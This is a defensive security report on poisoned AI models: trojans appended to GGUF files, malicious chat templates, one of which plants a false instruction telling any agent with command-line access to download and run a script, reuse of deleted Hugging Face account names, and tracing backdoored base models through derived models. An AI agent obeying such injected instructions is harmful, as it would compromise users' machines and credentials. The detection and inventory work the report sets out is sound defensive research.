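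The account Mir2k used both hiding places. It put a Windows trojan after the last tensor of two models, and later gave the models templates that made them ask the user to run a command. Running the command started the trojan, which steals browser passwords, records keystrokes and mines cryptocurrency. A second account, timdedid, used only the template. When a user's message contained a certain common phrase, the template inserted a false instruction telling any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Malspark could not retrieve that script. In both campaigns, loading the model did no harm on its own.

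### One repository name, three versions

Mir2k opened its account on 22 November and created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and had the names of models that people were expecting, such as `Qwen4-27B`. The other two changed over the next four days:

| Date | Bytes after the last tensor | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 24 November: uploads | Trojan | Ordinary |
| 26 November: first rewrite | Trojan | Malicious |
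| 26 November: second rewrite, about nine hours later | Trojan | Malicious, and effective on more machines |

A search for the name `Mir2k/Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF` returns everyone who downloaded any of the three versions, but their risks differ a good deal. The first version leaves a trojan on the disk that nothing starts. With either later version, every reply from the model includes a request to start the trojan.

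Many people were probably in the safer group. Local Model Watch reports that the five models had 1,502 downloads when the scan ran on 26 November. The three timdedid models had 482 by the next day, so at least 1,020 of the 1,502 were Mir2k's. Mir2k's total on 27 November was 1,946, so at least half of those downloads came before the scan. Nobody has published how many came before the first rewrite, and the repository name doesn't show whether a particular machine downloaded its copy before then.

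The template is inside the model file, so each rewrite of it needed a new commit and changed the file's hash. An AIBOM with the full commit ID would show which version a deployment had. But people often download a GGUF file through a browser or a desktop program and move it to their own folder, and then the file's hash is the only reliable way to identify the version.

Suppose a Brackwell engineer had read the template on 25 November, found it harmless and approved the repository for a deployment that, like deployment B, fetches the newest version at start-up. At its next restart after the rewrite, the deployment would have fetched the malicious template under the approved name. The review would also have been wrong, because the trojan was already in the file. Düzgün warns that neither antivirus engines nor tools that check only the file's last few kilobytes detect the compressed copy in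 the second model.

### The copy on Ollama

Ollama is a program for running models locally and a public hub for sharing them. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that one of the malicious files was still available there on 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. The Ollama page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick requested only the manifest, a short list of the model's parts and their hashes, and found that the model file's SHA-256 hash matched one in Malspark's analysis.

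The account name on Ollama is also timdedid, but the model is named `qwen3-1.7b-cyber`. On Hugging Face, the same account had published `qwen3.8-cyber-uncensored`, `qwen3-cyber-UNCENSORED-2` and `qwen3-cyber-UNCENSORED`. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), these three were byte-for-byte copies of one file. A search for any of the three names would miss the Ollama copy, and so would a search for their package URLs, which begin with `pkg:huggingface`. A search for `timdedid` alone would find all four, but only because the attacker kept the same account name.

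An analyst can find all four copies with one SHA-256 hash, whatever the files are called. Ollama names each part of a model by its SHA-256 hash, and Hugging Face's cache does the same for large files, so the analyst can search the file names for the published hash without reading gigabytes of weights. The analyst still has to hash any file stored under an ordinary name. A search for files ending in `.gguf` would miss Ollama's copies, which don't have that extension.

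A matching hash on Ollama is slightly weaker evidence than on Hugging Face. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* explains that an Ollama model consists of layers, including templates and settings. Ollama's *qwen3.5-abliterated*, a page for a model from another account, shows a 13-byte template with its own hash. A publisher can supply such a template in place of the one inside the GGUF file, so a malicious file could run with a harmless template, or a clean file with a malicious one. Faisal reports that the trap in the timdedid copy was intact, but inventories of Ollama models need the hash of the template layer as well as the hash of the model file.

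### Three ways to fingerprint the file

Besides hashing the whole file, people hash only the metadata, including the chat template, or only the tensors. llama.cpp's *llama-gguf-hash* hashes the tensors, all together and one by one, so that people can check the weights even after someone has updated the metadata.

The table shows whether two files would have the same fingerprint.

| Files compared | Whole file | Metadata | Tensors |
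|---|---|---|---|
| A timdedid file and its renamed copy on Ollama | Same | Same | Same |
| A Mir2k file before and after a template rewrite | Different | Different | Same |
| A clean file and the same file with a program added at the end | Different | Same | Same |
| Two copies with different model names in the metadata | Different | Different | Same |
| Two files with different weights but identical metadata | Different | Same | Different |

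The whole-file hash is the best of the three for identifying a known malicious file. It distinguishes Mir2k's versions and still matches a renamed copy. But the advisory has to list every version's hash. If it listed only the files online on 27 November, a search would miss everyone who had downloaded earlier. Mir2k's first model also has about half a megabyte of filler behind the trojan, and changing one byte of it would change the hash but leave the file just as dangerous.

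The metadata hash would stay the same after that change, because the filler isn't part of the metadata. It would also detect both template rewrites. But it is useless or even misleading for the first version of the Mir2k files, which still had the original templates. If Mir2k had taken somebody else's GGUF file and only added the trojan to the end, the metadata hash would be the same as the harmless file's. An analyst who relied on it would conclude that the two were the same model.

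The tensor hash, by contrast, would match all three versions of a Mir2k file, including versions that no advisory listed, as long as the attacker left the weights alone. It would also match the cleaned file that Malspark's tool gguf-radar produces, since the tool removes the hidden bytes and keeps the weights. But it would match any harmless model with the same weights too. On Ollama, an account called huihui_ai, with no known link to the attack, offers a model with almost the same name as Mir2k's first one, and its page shows 136,100 downloads. If that model has the same weights as Mir2k's, at the same precision, a tensor search would return all of those copies.

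An analyst could use the tensor hash to collect candidates, then sort them with the whole-file hash or a scan for bytes after the last tensor. None of the three hashes finds differently quantized versions, but a looser comparison may help. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which compares the architecture, tokenizer and weights of two models to assess whether they have a common origin. A common origin doesn't make a file malicious, so the result would again be a list of candidates.

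### What Syft records

Syft is a free tool from the software security company Anchore that lists the packages in a container image or folder. On Anchore's forum, Anvitha (2025) asked whether Syft would produce AI bills of materials (AIBOMs). The developers replied that they were working on it, and in September 2025 they linked to a proposal for GGUF files.

Under the proposal, Syft would read only the header, which is fast because it skips the weights. In the example record, the package URL is empty, the model's version is "unknown", and the file hash is blank unless another tool has already computed it. The developers also proposed hashing the metadata to create a stable identifier that would work across hubs.

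Anchore carried out most of this plan, adding GGUF support to Syft in version 1.38.0 in November 2025. In the source code of version 1.38.2, the GGUF record contains the file size, architecture, quantization, number of tensors, remaining metadata and a hash of the metadata, but no hash of the whole file. According to a comment in the code, the metadata hash lets users match identical models stored in different repositories or under different file names.

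This works well for timdedid, because all four copies would have the same metadata hash and one query would return them. But the comment is too strong, because files with the same metadata can differ. Syft could give the same identifier to a clean model and a copy with a trojan added at the end. The only field likely to differ is the file size, and the trojan adds about 11 megabytes to a file of several gigabytes. An analyst would notice the difference only by comparing the exact sizes or by calculating from the tensor table where the file should end.

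Malspark published SHA-256 hashes of files, which an analyst can't match against Syft's metadata hashes. A search would find nothing even if the file were there, as with the nullifAI models and their SHA-1 hashes. Researchers would also have to publish the metadata hash, calculated exactly as Syft calculates it. Syft uses a 64-bit hash from the xxHash family, which programmers choose for speed. llama.cpp offers the same kind of hash to developers for quick tests but recommends SHA-256 to users who want to be sure of a model's integrity.

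The documentation for version 1.42.0 of Anchore's *Syft* (February 2026) mentions only one model format, GGUF. The original proposal had left package URLs and the safetensors and ONNX model formats for later. Anchore has released newer versions since then.

A better identifier would probably keep the parts of the file separate. The UOR Foundation's software for GGUF does this. It puts the metadata and the list of tensors into a fixed order, and hashes each tensor and each long piece of text with SHA-256 before combining them. The fixed order matters because the GGUF specification doesn't require one, so two programs can write the same model as different bytes. A design like this could show which part of a model had changed. The bytes after the last tensor would still need a separate check or a hash of the whole file.

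### The chat template as an inventory item

Brackwell's record for deployment A lists `chat_template.jinja` with its own hash. If Brackwell switched to a GGUF version of the model, an inventory tool that lists files would record one file and one hash. The template would no longer appear in the list, although the deployment would still use one.

CycloneDX allows a chat template to be a component, but tools don't necessarily record it as one. Syft's proposed CycloneDX output for GGUF had properties for the format version, quantization, architecture, number of tensors and licence, and the developers advised against copying all the metadata into it. The released record has a field for the remaining metadata. According to Anchore's description, the template's text belongs in that field, as one value among many and without its own hash. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a commercial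 product whose records cover a model's provenance, licence, architecture, inputs and outputs, training context and risk assessment, but it doesn't list chat templates.

Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a large-scale study of GGUF templates, also notes that most practitioners can see little of what their models receive at run time. This isn't hard to fix. A script can read the template from the GGUF header, compute the SHA-256 hash of its text and add it to the AIBOM as a component inside the model. The hash would then match the same template in any other model, even one that had different weights and a new name and came from an account nobody had reported. Engineers could also compare the template with the one from the model's original maker. A difference wouldn't prove tampering, because people who convert models often correct mistakes in templates, but someone should read the changed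 lines.

The script should read the file on the company's own disk. Pillar Security's *LLM backdoors at the inference level*, which described poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025, warned that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template online while the download contains a different one. Even the template on the disk may not be the one in use, since llama.cpp and Ollama both let an operator supply another. Supplying a reviewed template is a sensible defence against both campaigns. It also changes the result of an exposure search, because a deployment that always used its own template never received the malicious instructions, even if its GGUF file contains them. The inventory can show this only if it records the template that the program loaded.

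Suppose three Brackwell employees tried these models on Windows laptops. The first downloaded a Mir2k model on 25 November, the second downloaded the same model on 27 November, and the third downloaded the timdedid copy from Ollama on 28 November. A search of download folders for the five Hugging Face names finds the first two laptops. A search for the published hashes finds the second and third, but finds the first only if the advisory includes the earlier version's hash.

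The security team should take all three files out of use but keep copies as evidence. On the first laptop, nothing asked the user to start the trojan. On the second, the team can look for the folder `%APPDATA%\ollie`, which the trojan creates, and ask the employee whether she ran a command the model suggested. KIberblick cautions that finding no traces doesn't prove that nothing happened. What happened on the third laptop depends on whether the model was connected to an agent that could run commands, and the agent's command log is the best place to look. If the log shows that the agent ran the script, the team should wipe the laptop and replace its credentials, because nobody except the attackers knows what the script installed.

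## Deleted account names that someone else can register

Mir2k kept the account and changed the files behind a repository name, but an account name can also change owners. When a user or organization deletes its Hugging Face account, the name becomes available again, and whoever registers it can create repositories with the same names as the old ones. A program that asks for `owner/model` then receives the new owner's files. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the problem in *Model Namespace Reuse* and tested it on Google's and Microsoft's model catalogs.

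Hugging Face has an ordinary reason to make deleted account names available again. In the forum thread *Delete organizations / models from the Hub*, users who set up an account incorrectly ask for its deletion so that they can start over, and a staff member deletes it. If Hugging Face retired every deleted name, these users could not register theirs again.

### Deletion and transfer

If an owner simply deletes the account, its models disappear too. Requests for them return a 404 error, and programs that need to download them stop working until somebody recreates the repository. These failures may alert users to the deletion.

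When an owner transfers its models to another account, for example after a company takeover, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, on its website and in its libraries, so nobody has to change any code. But if the old owner then deletes its account, and a stranger registers the account name and uploads a model under the model's old name, the redirect stops and requests go to the stranger's model. Users see no outage at any point, which makes the switch less likely to raise suspicion, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk*.

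A weekly script that reports unreachable repositories would catch a deletion if it ran before someone else registered the account name. It would miss a transfer, because a redirected repository is still reachable. The script should therefore also report any request that is redirected to a different owner, and check whether the old owner's account still exists.

### Tests on two cloud catalogs

Google's Vertex AI is a cloud service for running models, and its catalog, Model Garden, lets customers deploy many Hugging Face models in a few clicks. Saraf and Balassiano checked the models Google had marked as verified and found several whose owners' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of those account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, a program that connects to an attacker's server and accepts commands from it. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained control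 of the container that ran it, which had limited scope within Google's cloud.

They also found several models with missing owners on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and repeated the test there. This time the reverse shell had the permissions of the Azure endpoint, which could give an attacker initial access to a customer's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code after each demonstration. They found more such models on Kaggle, Google's data science site, but reported no takeover there. They also found thousands of GitHub repositories, some well known, with code that refers to models under names anyone could register.

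They gave only "several" and "thousands" as counts, and they blurred names in their screenshots. A full list would have shown attackers which names to register, but without one, defenders have nothing to compare with their inventories, so each organization has to check its own names.

A catalog can also hide where a model came from. A customer who deploys a Hugging Face model through Model Garden may record Google as the source, so a later search for the Hugging Face name would find nothing.

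Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalog every day for models with missing owners and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which blocks deployment. The researchers also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but mentioned no fix by either company. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* also reports no fix other than Google's scans. If those scans check only whether the owner exists, they will miss a deleted name that a stranger registers before the next scan.

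Hugging Face doesn't appear to have announced since then that it has stopped releasing names, so in December 2026 a security team should assume that strangers can still register them. A related problem affects Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts. A Space's web address joins the owner's name and the application's name with a hyphen, so `a-b/c` and `a/b-c` have the same address. If the owner of one deletes it, a stranger can claim the address by creating the other, without needing the original account name. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) counted 5,069 deleted applications in 30 days of spring 2025. It also found nine outside websites that still embedded a deleted application whose address an attacker could claim, and called this a lower bound.

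### Brackwell's records, with dates

Suppose `example-lab`, which makes the model in Brackwell's deployments A and B, sells its business to a company called Northfield. Deployment A requests a fixed revision, and deployment B requests the newest one.

| Date in 2026 | Event | A runs | B runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Brackwell builds both systems and writes their inventory records | Original | Original |
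| 2 March | `example-lab` transfers the model to `northfield/letters-7b` and deletes its account | Original | Original |
| 20 April | A stranger registers `example-lab` and uploads `letters-7b` with a tampered chat template | Original | Original |
| 27 April | Both systems restart | Original, from its local cache | The stranger's version |
| 11 May | A researcher reports `example-lab/letters-7b` as malicious | Original | The stranger's version |

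On 11 May, a search for the name returns both deployments. The analyst can tell from deployment A's record that it is a false alarm, because the commit hash belongs to the original repository. If the record contained only the name, the analyst would have to investigate A as well.

Deployment B is a real case, but the analyst could wrongly rule it out because of the date on its record. Suppose the researcher says that the malicious repository appeared on 20 April. B's record is from 12 January, so the analyst might conclude that Brackwell got the model long before the attack. The record was accurate when the engineers wrote it, and it still has the name that B requests, but it doesn't show that B downloaded the model again on 27 April. A start-up log with the commit and date would show this, and so would B's Hugging Face cache if it survived.

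Suppose that in June Northfield discovers a backdoor in the original weights and publishes a warning about `northfield/letters-7b`. A search for that name finds nothing at Brackwell because both deployment records have the old owner's name. Yet deployment A is still running those weights, and deployment B ran them until 27 April. If the warning includes the commit or the file hashes, the analyst can find A, because a transfer keeps the repository's history. For B, the analyst again needs the logs.

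A simple check of repository creation dates would have warned Brackwell before the researcher did. Hugging Face's public interface gives these dates for every repository. If a repository was created after the inventory record, the record must refer to an earlier repository with the same name. From 20 April, the check would have shown that `example-lab/letters-7b` was created more than three months after Brackwell's records. Some alerts would be harmless, since owners sometimes delete and recreate their own repositories, but the check works even for records that have only a name and a date.

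### What pinning to a revision guarantees

Pinning means requesting one exact commit instead of the newest version. In the transformers library it takes one extra argument:

```python
AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "example-lab/letters-7b",
    revision="3f9c1e7a5b2d4860c1f7e93ab6d504287ce1f09b",
)
```

Git computes a commit hash from the contents of the repository's files, the commit message, the date and the previous commit's hash. Large weight files are stored separately, but Git keeps a small pointer to each one that includes its SHA-256 hash, so changing the weights also changes the commit hash. A stranger who uploads different files gets a different hash, so a program that requests the old one will receive either the original files or an error.

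A branch name such as `main` gives no such protection, because the branch moves with every new commit. A tag such as `v1.0.0` doesn't either, because its owner can move it and a new owner of the account name can create a tag with the same name.

A stranger who had copied the original repository could also upload its entire history and add a malicious commit. Programs pinned to an original commit would still receive the original files, while unpinned ones would get the malicious version. A successful download of a pinned revision therefore doesn't prove that the original owner still controls the account.

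Pinning doesn't keep the files available. If deployment A's cache had been empty on 27 April, the restart would probably have failed, because the stranger's repository didn't contain the requested commit. An engineer might then delete the `revision` argument to get the service running again, and the program would load the stranger's files.

For sensitive or production systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning the model and then copying it to storage that the company controls. Brackwell's record of the copy should still include the Hugging Face name and commit. The copy remains even if Hugging Face removes the original as malicious, so an exposure search has to cover the company's own storage.

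A pin applies to one repository, but a model can depend on several. The `auto_map` entry in `config.json` can point to Python code in a different repository, which transformers pins with a separate setting, `code_revision`. If the engineer leaves that setting out, the library fetches the newest code from there. Deployment A could therefore pin its weights and still run a stranger's code, if its settings allow code from repositories. The inventory needs an entry for the second repository, with its own commit.

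Pinning also doesn't protect against a version that was already bad when the engineer chose it, and it blocks later fixes as well as later attacks.

### How many projects pin their models

Very few public projects pin every model they load. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel used static analysis to examine the 1,668 repositories that use transformers among the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub. They classed 1,618 as unsafe, 48 as partially safe and 2 as safe. A request for a model, tokenizer, dataset or file counted as unsafe if it specified no revision, or only a branch or tag name. Their headline figure of 99% includes the partially safe repositories, which apparently pin only some requests. Without those, the unsafe share is 97%.

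"Unsafe" describes how the code requests a model. It doesn't mean that the model's name is free to register or that anyone has attacked the project. Hinds and Kammel also don't report how many of the 15,320 files they flagged were tests or examples, which matter less than code in production. Popular public repositories aren't a sample of company deployments either. For example, a company might use an unpinned public project but set the revision in its own private configuration.

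In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) addressed some of these problems by sorting projects by hand. They sampled popular repositories, left out tutorials and general-purpose frameworks, and kept 401 applications that used existing models for their main functions. Of these, 47 (12%) specified a version for any model. The equivalent share in *Silent Injection* is about 3%, if its partially safe repositories are those with some pins. Part of the difference is that Yasmin and colleagues accepted tags as versions and included models from PyTorch Hub, another distribution site. They copied the repositories in February 2024.

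Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, found at least one request without a fixed model version in 72 of 200 projects, or 36%. That doesn't contradict the 97% in *Silent Injection*, because the two teams measured different things. Mahmoudi and colleagues studied projects that use language models, including models behind an API, and counted names such as `gpt-4o` that a provider can redirect to a newer model. (For deployment C, a dated name such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` is the closest thing to a pin.)

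The program that Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) use in *LLM Code Smells* reads one file at a time, so it can't see a version that a developer has set elsewhere. They tested an extended form of the program on hand-labelled files. Of its 97 alerts about versions, 13 were wrong, and it missed 14 of 98 real cases.

### Searching source code for model names

Because so many projects write the model's name directly in their code, a text search can partly substitute for an inventory. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, published in October, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for the exact names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged. They found 3,757 of the names, in 5,040 repositories.

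Brackwell could run the same search over its own code in minutes. A matching name wouldn't show which revision the program loads or whether anybody runs the program. The name that Nguyen and colleagues found most often, with 976 matches, belongs to a tiny model that Hugging Face made for automated tests.

Nguyen and colleagues also analysed 1,156 Python files for recurring ways of using the flagged models, and found none in which the code checked where a model came from. Their method picks out the most frequent patterns, so it could have missed a few developers who do check, but such checks are clearly not common.

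Brackwell's source code may be the only place where a model's name appears. In 236 of the 401 applications that Yasmin and colleagues examined, the models' names appeared in the code but not in the documentation or configuration files. An inventory tool that reads only configuration files would miss all of those models. Saraf and Balassiano recommend searching comments and default arguments too. Hinds and Kammel wrote rule *B615* for Bandit, a free security scanner for Python. The rule flags Hugging Face downloads that lack a commit hash. Brackwell's engineers could run it before they build the inventory, add the missing hashes, and look up each repository's owner and creation date.

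## Following a bad base model into adapters, merges and quantized copies

Searching source code for a model's name finds programs that load that model, but not programs that load something made from it. Suppose a researcher reports that `example-lab/base-7b` has a backdoor that makes it misbehave when its input contains a trigger. Brackwell doesn't run `base-7b` itself, but it does run `letters-7b`, which `example-lab` made by training `base-7b` further. That training changed the weights, so the hash of the bad weight file doesn't match any file at Brackwell.

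Besides adapters and quantized copies, people make new models from old ones by fine-tuning, which continues training and changes the weights, and by merging, which combines the weights of several models, usually by some form of averaging. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) counted 243,502 fine-tunes, 270,177 adapters, 124,908 quantized copies and 14,455 merges on Hugging Face in February 2026. These counts include only models whose parent they could identify.

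*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traces 98,436 of the 109,211 models in its sample to 161 base models. About 43% of the base models in the sample were themselves fine-tuned from other models, so a search for models derived from a bad base often has to cover several generations.

### How Hugging Face records a parent

The text on a model's Hugging Face page comes from a file called the model card, which begins with a block of metadata. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the author of a derived model can enter its parent there:

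```yaml
base_model: example-lab/base-7b
base_model_relation: finetune
```

On Hugging Face, a model's author names its parent in the `base_model` field, or several parents if the model is a merge. Stating the relation between parent and child is optional because Hugging Face tries to infer it. The site shows the parent on the child's page and builds a "model tree", which lets a visitor list the fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies of a given base. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises authors to publish quantized versions in separate repositories and link them to the original through `base_model`.

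The model tree is the obvious place to start and takes minutes to check, but in Hugging Face's examples the field contains only a name, not a commit. If `base-7b` was bad for two weeks, the tree can't show which children came from the bad revisions. The `pedigree.ancestors` field in an AIBOM can include the commit, as Brackwell's record for deployment A does, but only if whoever wrote the record knew it.

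Nothing checks that a model card names the right parent, either. When a developer of ordinary software lists the wrong dependency, the program usually fails to install or run, and the developer notices. A model whose card names the wrong parent still works, so the mistake stays, as Stalnaker points out in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*. Some model developers also have reasons to hide a parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) mentions the Llama3-V project, which turned out in June 2024 to be largely a copy of another model.

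If the parent's owner deletes it, the child's card still contains the old name, which an analyst can use to group the children. But Hugging Face may well take down a backdoored base soon after the disclosure, so it is worth saving the list of descendants on the first day. If a stranger registers the deleted account's name and uploads a model under the old name, the children's cards will refer to the stranger's model.

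If the field is empty, the parent's name may still be recorded elsewhere. An adapter's own configuration usually contains the name of its base, because a program needs it to load the two together. Wei and colleagues used that setting when a model's tags had no parent. An ordinary `config.json` can contain the name too. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) shows the file from a chatbot called `bigjoedata/rockchatbot`, and its first line is the name of a Microsoft model.

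The text of a model card can also help identify the parent model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a test on 2,055 derived models whose cards had lost their metadata block. A script that took the first model name in the remaining text as the parent was right 54% of the time. A machine-learning method that predicts missing links from the rest of the family graph was right with its first guess 44% of the time. Searching the card's text is the better first step, and it needs no training.

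### How many models have a recorded parent

*An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of these records. Over four days in July 2024, the researchers collected metadata for 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets, mostly through Hugging Face's API. They also scraped the web pages of 7,258 models, nearly all of which required visitors to accept terms first. They converted names to Hugging Face's internal identifiers where they could, then drew a graph with a link from each declared parent to its child.

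Only 117,245 of the models (15.4%) had a declared parent, and 75,516 (9.9%) had a declared training dataset. In the finished graph, 635,966 models had no links.

Many of the entries that did exist were hard to use. In 16,477 cases, the author had given the parent's name without its owner. One name, `roberta-base`, belonged to 40 different models, and the researchers assumed that authors meant the most popular one. They couldn't match 2,501 declared parents to any model on the site. In addition, 675 models were listed as their own parent, and one model had the same parent listed 64 times.

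Larger studies have since found more recorded parents. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) put the share of models with a recorded parent at under 30% when the site had about 1.5 million models. In February 2026 Wei and colleagues found a usable parent link for 750,495 of 2,556,240 models, or 29.4%, nearly double the share in July 2024. The share probably rose partly because many programs now fill in the card when they upload a model. Wei and colleagues also searched adapter configurations, which may account for some of the increase.

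Some of the 70% of models that list no parent never had one. In the 2024 data, 5,660 models were named `ppo-LunarLander-v2`, a small game-playing model that people typically train from scratch as an exercise. Nobody has a good count of the models that have a parent but no record of it.

Records of training data are often missing, even for models that have attracted some attention. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 152,246 models, made up of those with at least one like in August 2025 and their ancestors. They could link only 39,942 (26%) to a training dataset.

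Estimates differ even on how many models have any documentation. Horwitz and colleagues say that over 60% have none. In the same year, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reported model cards for 67% of 1.86 million models. Nearly empty cards may explain part of the gap, since the shortest that Laufer and colleagues found had 11 characters.

Ajibode and colleagues worked on the narrower problem of identifying how a child model was derived from a known parent. Fine-tuned and quantized models tend to have different settings in their configuration files, so a trained classifier can often tell them apart. Adding the classifier's predictions raised the number of family chains in which every step had a known type from 31,795 to 131,788. This could help an analyst with a long list of descendants decide which ones to test first, though it doesn't find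 any new parents.

### How one empty field hides a whole branch

Suppose this is the true family of `base-7b`:

```
base-7b
├── 2 quantized copies
├── letters-7b              fine-tune
│   ├── 2 adapters
│   └── 3 quantized copies
└── chat-7b                 fine-tune
    ├── 4 adapters
    ├── 3 quantized copies
    └── office-7b           merge of chat-7b and other-7b
        └── 5 quantized copies
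```

`base-7b` has 22 descendants. If the `base_model` field is empty for `chat-7b` but correct for every other model, a search down from `base-7b` finds only 8 of them: the two quantized copies, `letters-7b` and the five models made from it. It misses the other 14, although 13 of them have correct records. If instead the record for `office-7b` listed `other-7b` but omitted `chat-7b`, the search would miss 6 models. An empty field on one of the quantized copies would hide only that copy.

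The losses grow with each generation. If every link has the same chance *p* of being on record, independently of the others, a search finds a model *d* generations down with probability *p*^*d*. This family has 4 models in the first generation, 13 in the second and 5 in the third, so the expected number found is

4*p* + 13*p*² + 5*p*³.

Following the recorded links reaches an average of 17.8 of the 22 models when 90% of links are on record, and 5.9 when half are. Real chains can be longer than the one in this example. The chains that Stalnaker and colleagues could trace had a median length of four models and a maximum of 40. In 83% of them, the owner of the last model owned none of the others, so a warning from the base model's maker may have to pass through several unrelated owners.

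In one of the model families that Laufer and colleagues drew, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants. Only two of its 18 direct children had children of their own, so the other 128 descendants all came through those two. If the base-model field had been empty for those two models, a search from Granite 3.1 would have found 16 descendants and missed 130.

An organization can avoid much of this by searching in the other direction. Brackwell only needs to know whether its own few models came from `base-7b`, so the analyst can start with each deployed model and look up its parent, then the parent's parent. Suppose Brackwell ran a quantized copy of `office-7b`. The analyst would get as far as `chat-7b` and find no recorded parent. Few people train a chat model of that size from scratch, so the gap would be suspicious, and the analyst would know which model to investigate. A search down from `base-7b`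 would just return a list without Brackwell's model in it.

### Working out the parent from the model itself

When records are missing, an analyst may still be able to tell from the weights where a model came from. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the cosine between a parent's and child's weights, treated as two long lists of numbers, is usually close to 1, compared with close to 0 for two models trained separately. *modelDNA* describes a tool built partly on this idea. The tool samples the same positions in both models, reading 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, and takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer. For a quantized GGUF copy of Mistral-7B, the cosine was 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

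The tool combines the cosine with three other measures and reports a match only when the estimated probability is at least 0.90. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 15 models whose makers had documented their parents, comparing each model with 8 candidates. The candidate was the parent in 13 of the 120 pairs. The tool ranked it first every time and reported no false matches among the other 107 pairs.

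That is a good result on a small test. With no false alarms in 107 pairs, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%, and with 13 correct answers out of 13, the true success rate could be as low as about 80% (both at 95% confidence, treating the pairs as independent). Brackwell could accept those rates for a handful of models. They matter much more for a search of the whole hub, since a false-alarm rate of 1% over 2.5 million models would produce about 25,000 wrong matches.

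Results also depend on how people have changed the model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that the direct comparison can't handle copies in GPTQ, another quantized format, because of how it stores the numbers. Similarity scores also dropped clearly for some fine-tuned models. The paper's own method, which compares how models compute instead of their raw weights, gave scores close to 1 for every fine-tune tested. For GGUF copies, the *modelDNA* tool avoids the storage problem by converting the sampled numbers back before comparing them.

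Merges are harder, because there are several parents, but the arithmetic helps. Most merging methods produce something close to a weighted average. If *y* is a sample of the merged model's weights and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the same samples from the possible parents, then

*y* ≈ *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂ + …, where the *α* values add up to 1.

A standard least-squares fit can estimate the *α* values, but the parents of a merge are usually fine-tunes of one base, and their near-identical weights make them hard to tell apart. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore subtract the shared base from the merge and its parents and fit only the differences. On a merge with a published recipe, their estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. An analyst could use this method to learn, for example, that a merge is 30% `chat-7b` even if its author never mentioned `chat-7b`.

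High similarity between two models doesn't show which came first, or whether one was made from the other. If a clean base has one backdoored fine-tune, every other fine-tune of that base will also resemble the bad one, though none of them came from it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a way to tell which model came from which. A fine-tuned model fits its training examples unusually well, and models made from it inherit some of that fit. If `letters-7b` fits the examples used to train `chat-7b`, it probably came from `chat-7b` and not just from the same base. The method needs only the probabilities that each model gives to a text, not the weights, and the paper tests it on 25 family trees.

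Other methods test a model through its ordinary replies, so they are relevant to deployment C, where Brackwell has no files. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares a suspect model's answers with those of a possible parent and of unrelated models. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text replies from the suspect, but it needs full access to the possible parent, which anyone has if the parent's weights are public. It also assumes that the provider isn't trying to defeat the test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a provable limit on false alarms, which is rare in this field. It relies on the tendency of models to retain the last part of their training best, so it works only for someone who knows the order of the parent's training data. That is probably the parent's maker, not Brackwell.

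None of the weight-based methods can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an old one's answers without copying any weights. An analyst can find those links only in documents, and a modern model can have many. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) lists 409 models, datasets and other items upstream of the open model Olmo 3 Instruct, some eight steps away. Across all the models in that audit, Hugging Face cards were the only evidence for just 7.3% of the links, so an analyst has to read papers and code as well.

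### Whether the fault is passed on

Whether a deployed model that came from the bad base has the same fault depends first on the kind of fault. If the base's pickle file runs malicious code when opened, a model fine-tuned from it is often clean, because the training program writes a new file. The person at risk is whoever loaded the base to fine-tune it. If a Brackwell engineer did that, the training machine needs attention even though the resulting model may be harmless.

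Scan results only loosely support the idea that derived models inherit a parent's problems. Nguyen and colleagues found 419 models whose cards listed one of their flagged models as the parent, and scanners had flagged 43 of them. The number is low partly because some models had not been scanned. One popular flagged model had 24 children, most of which had no scan result, and only four had moved to safetensors.

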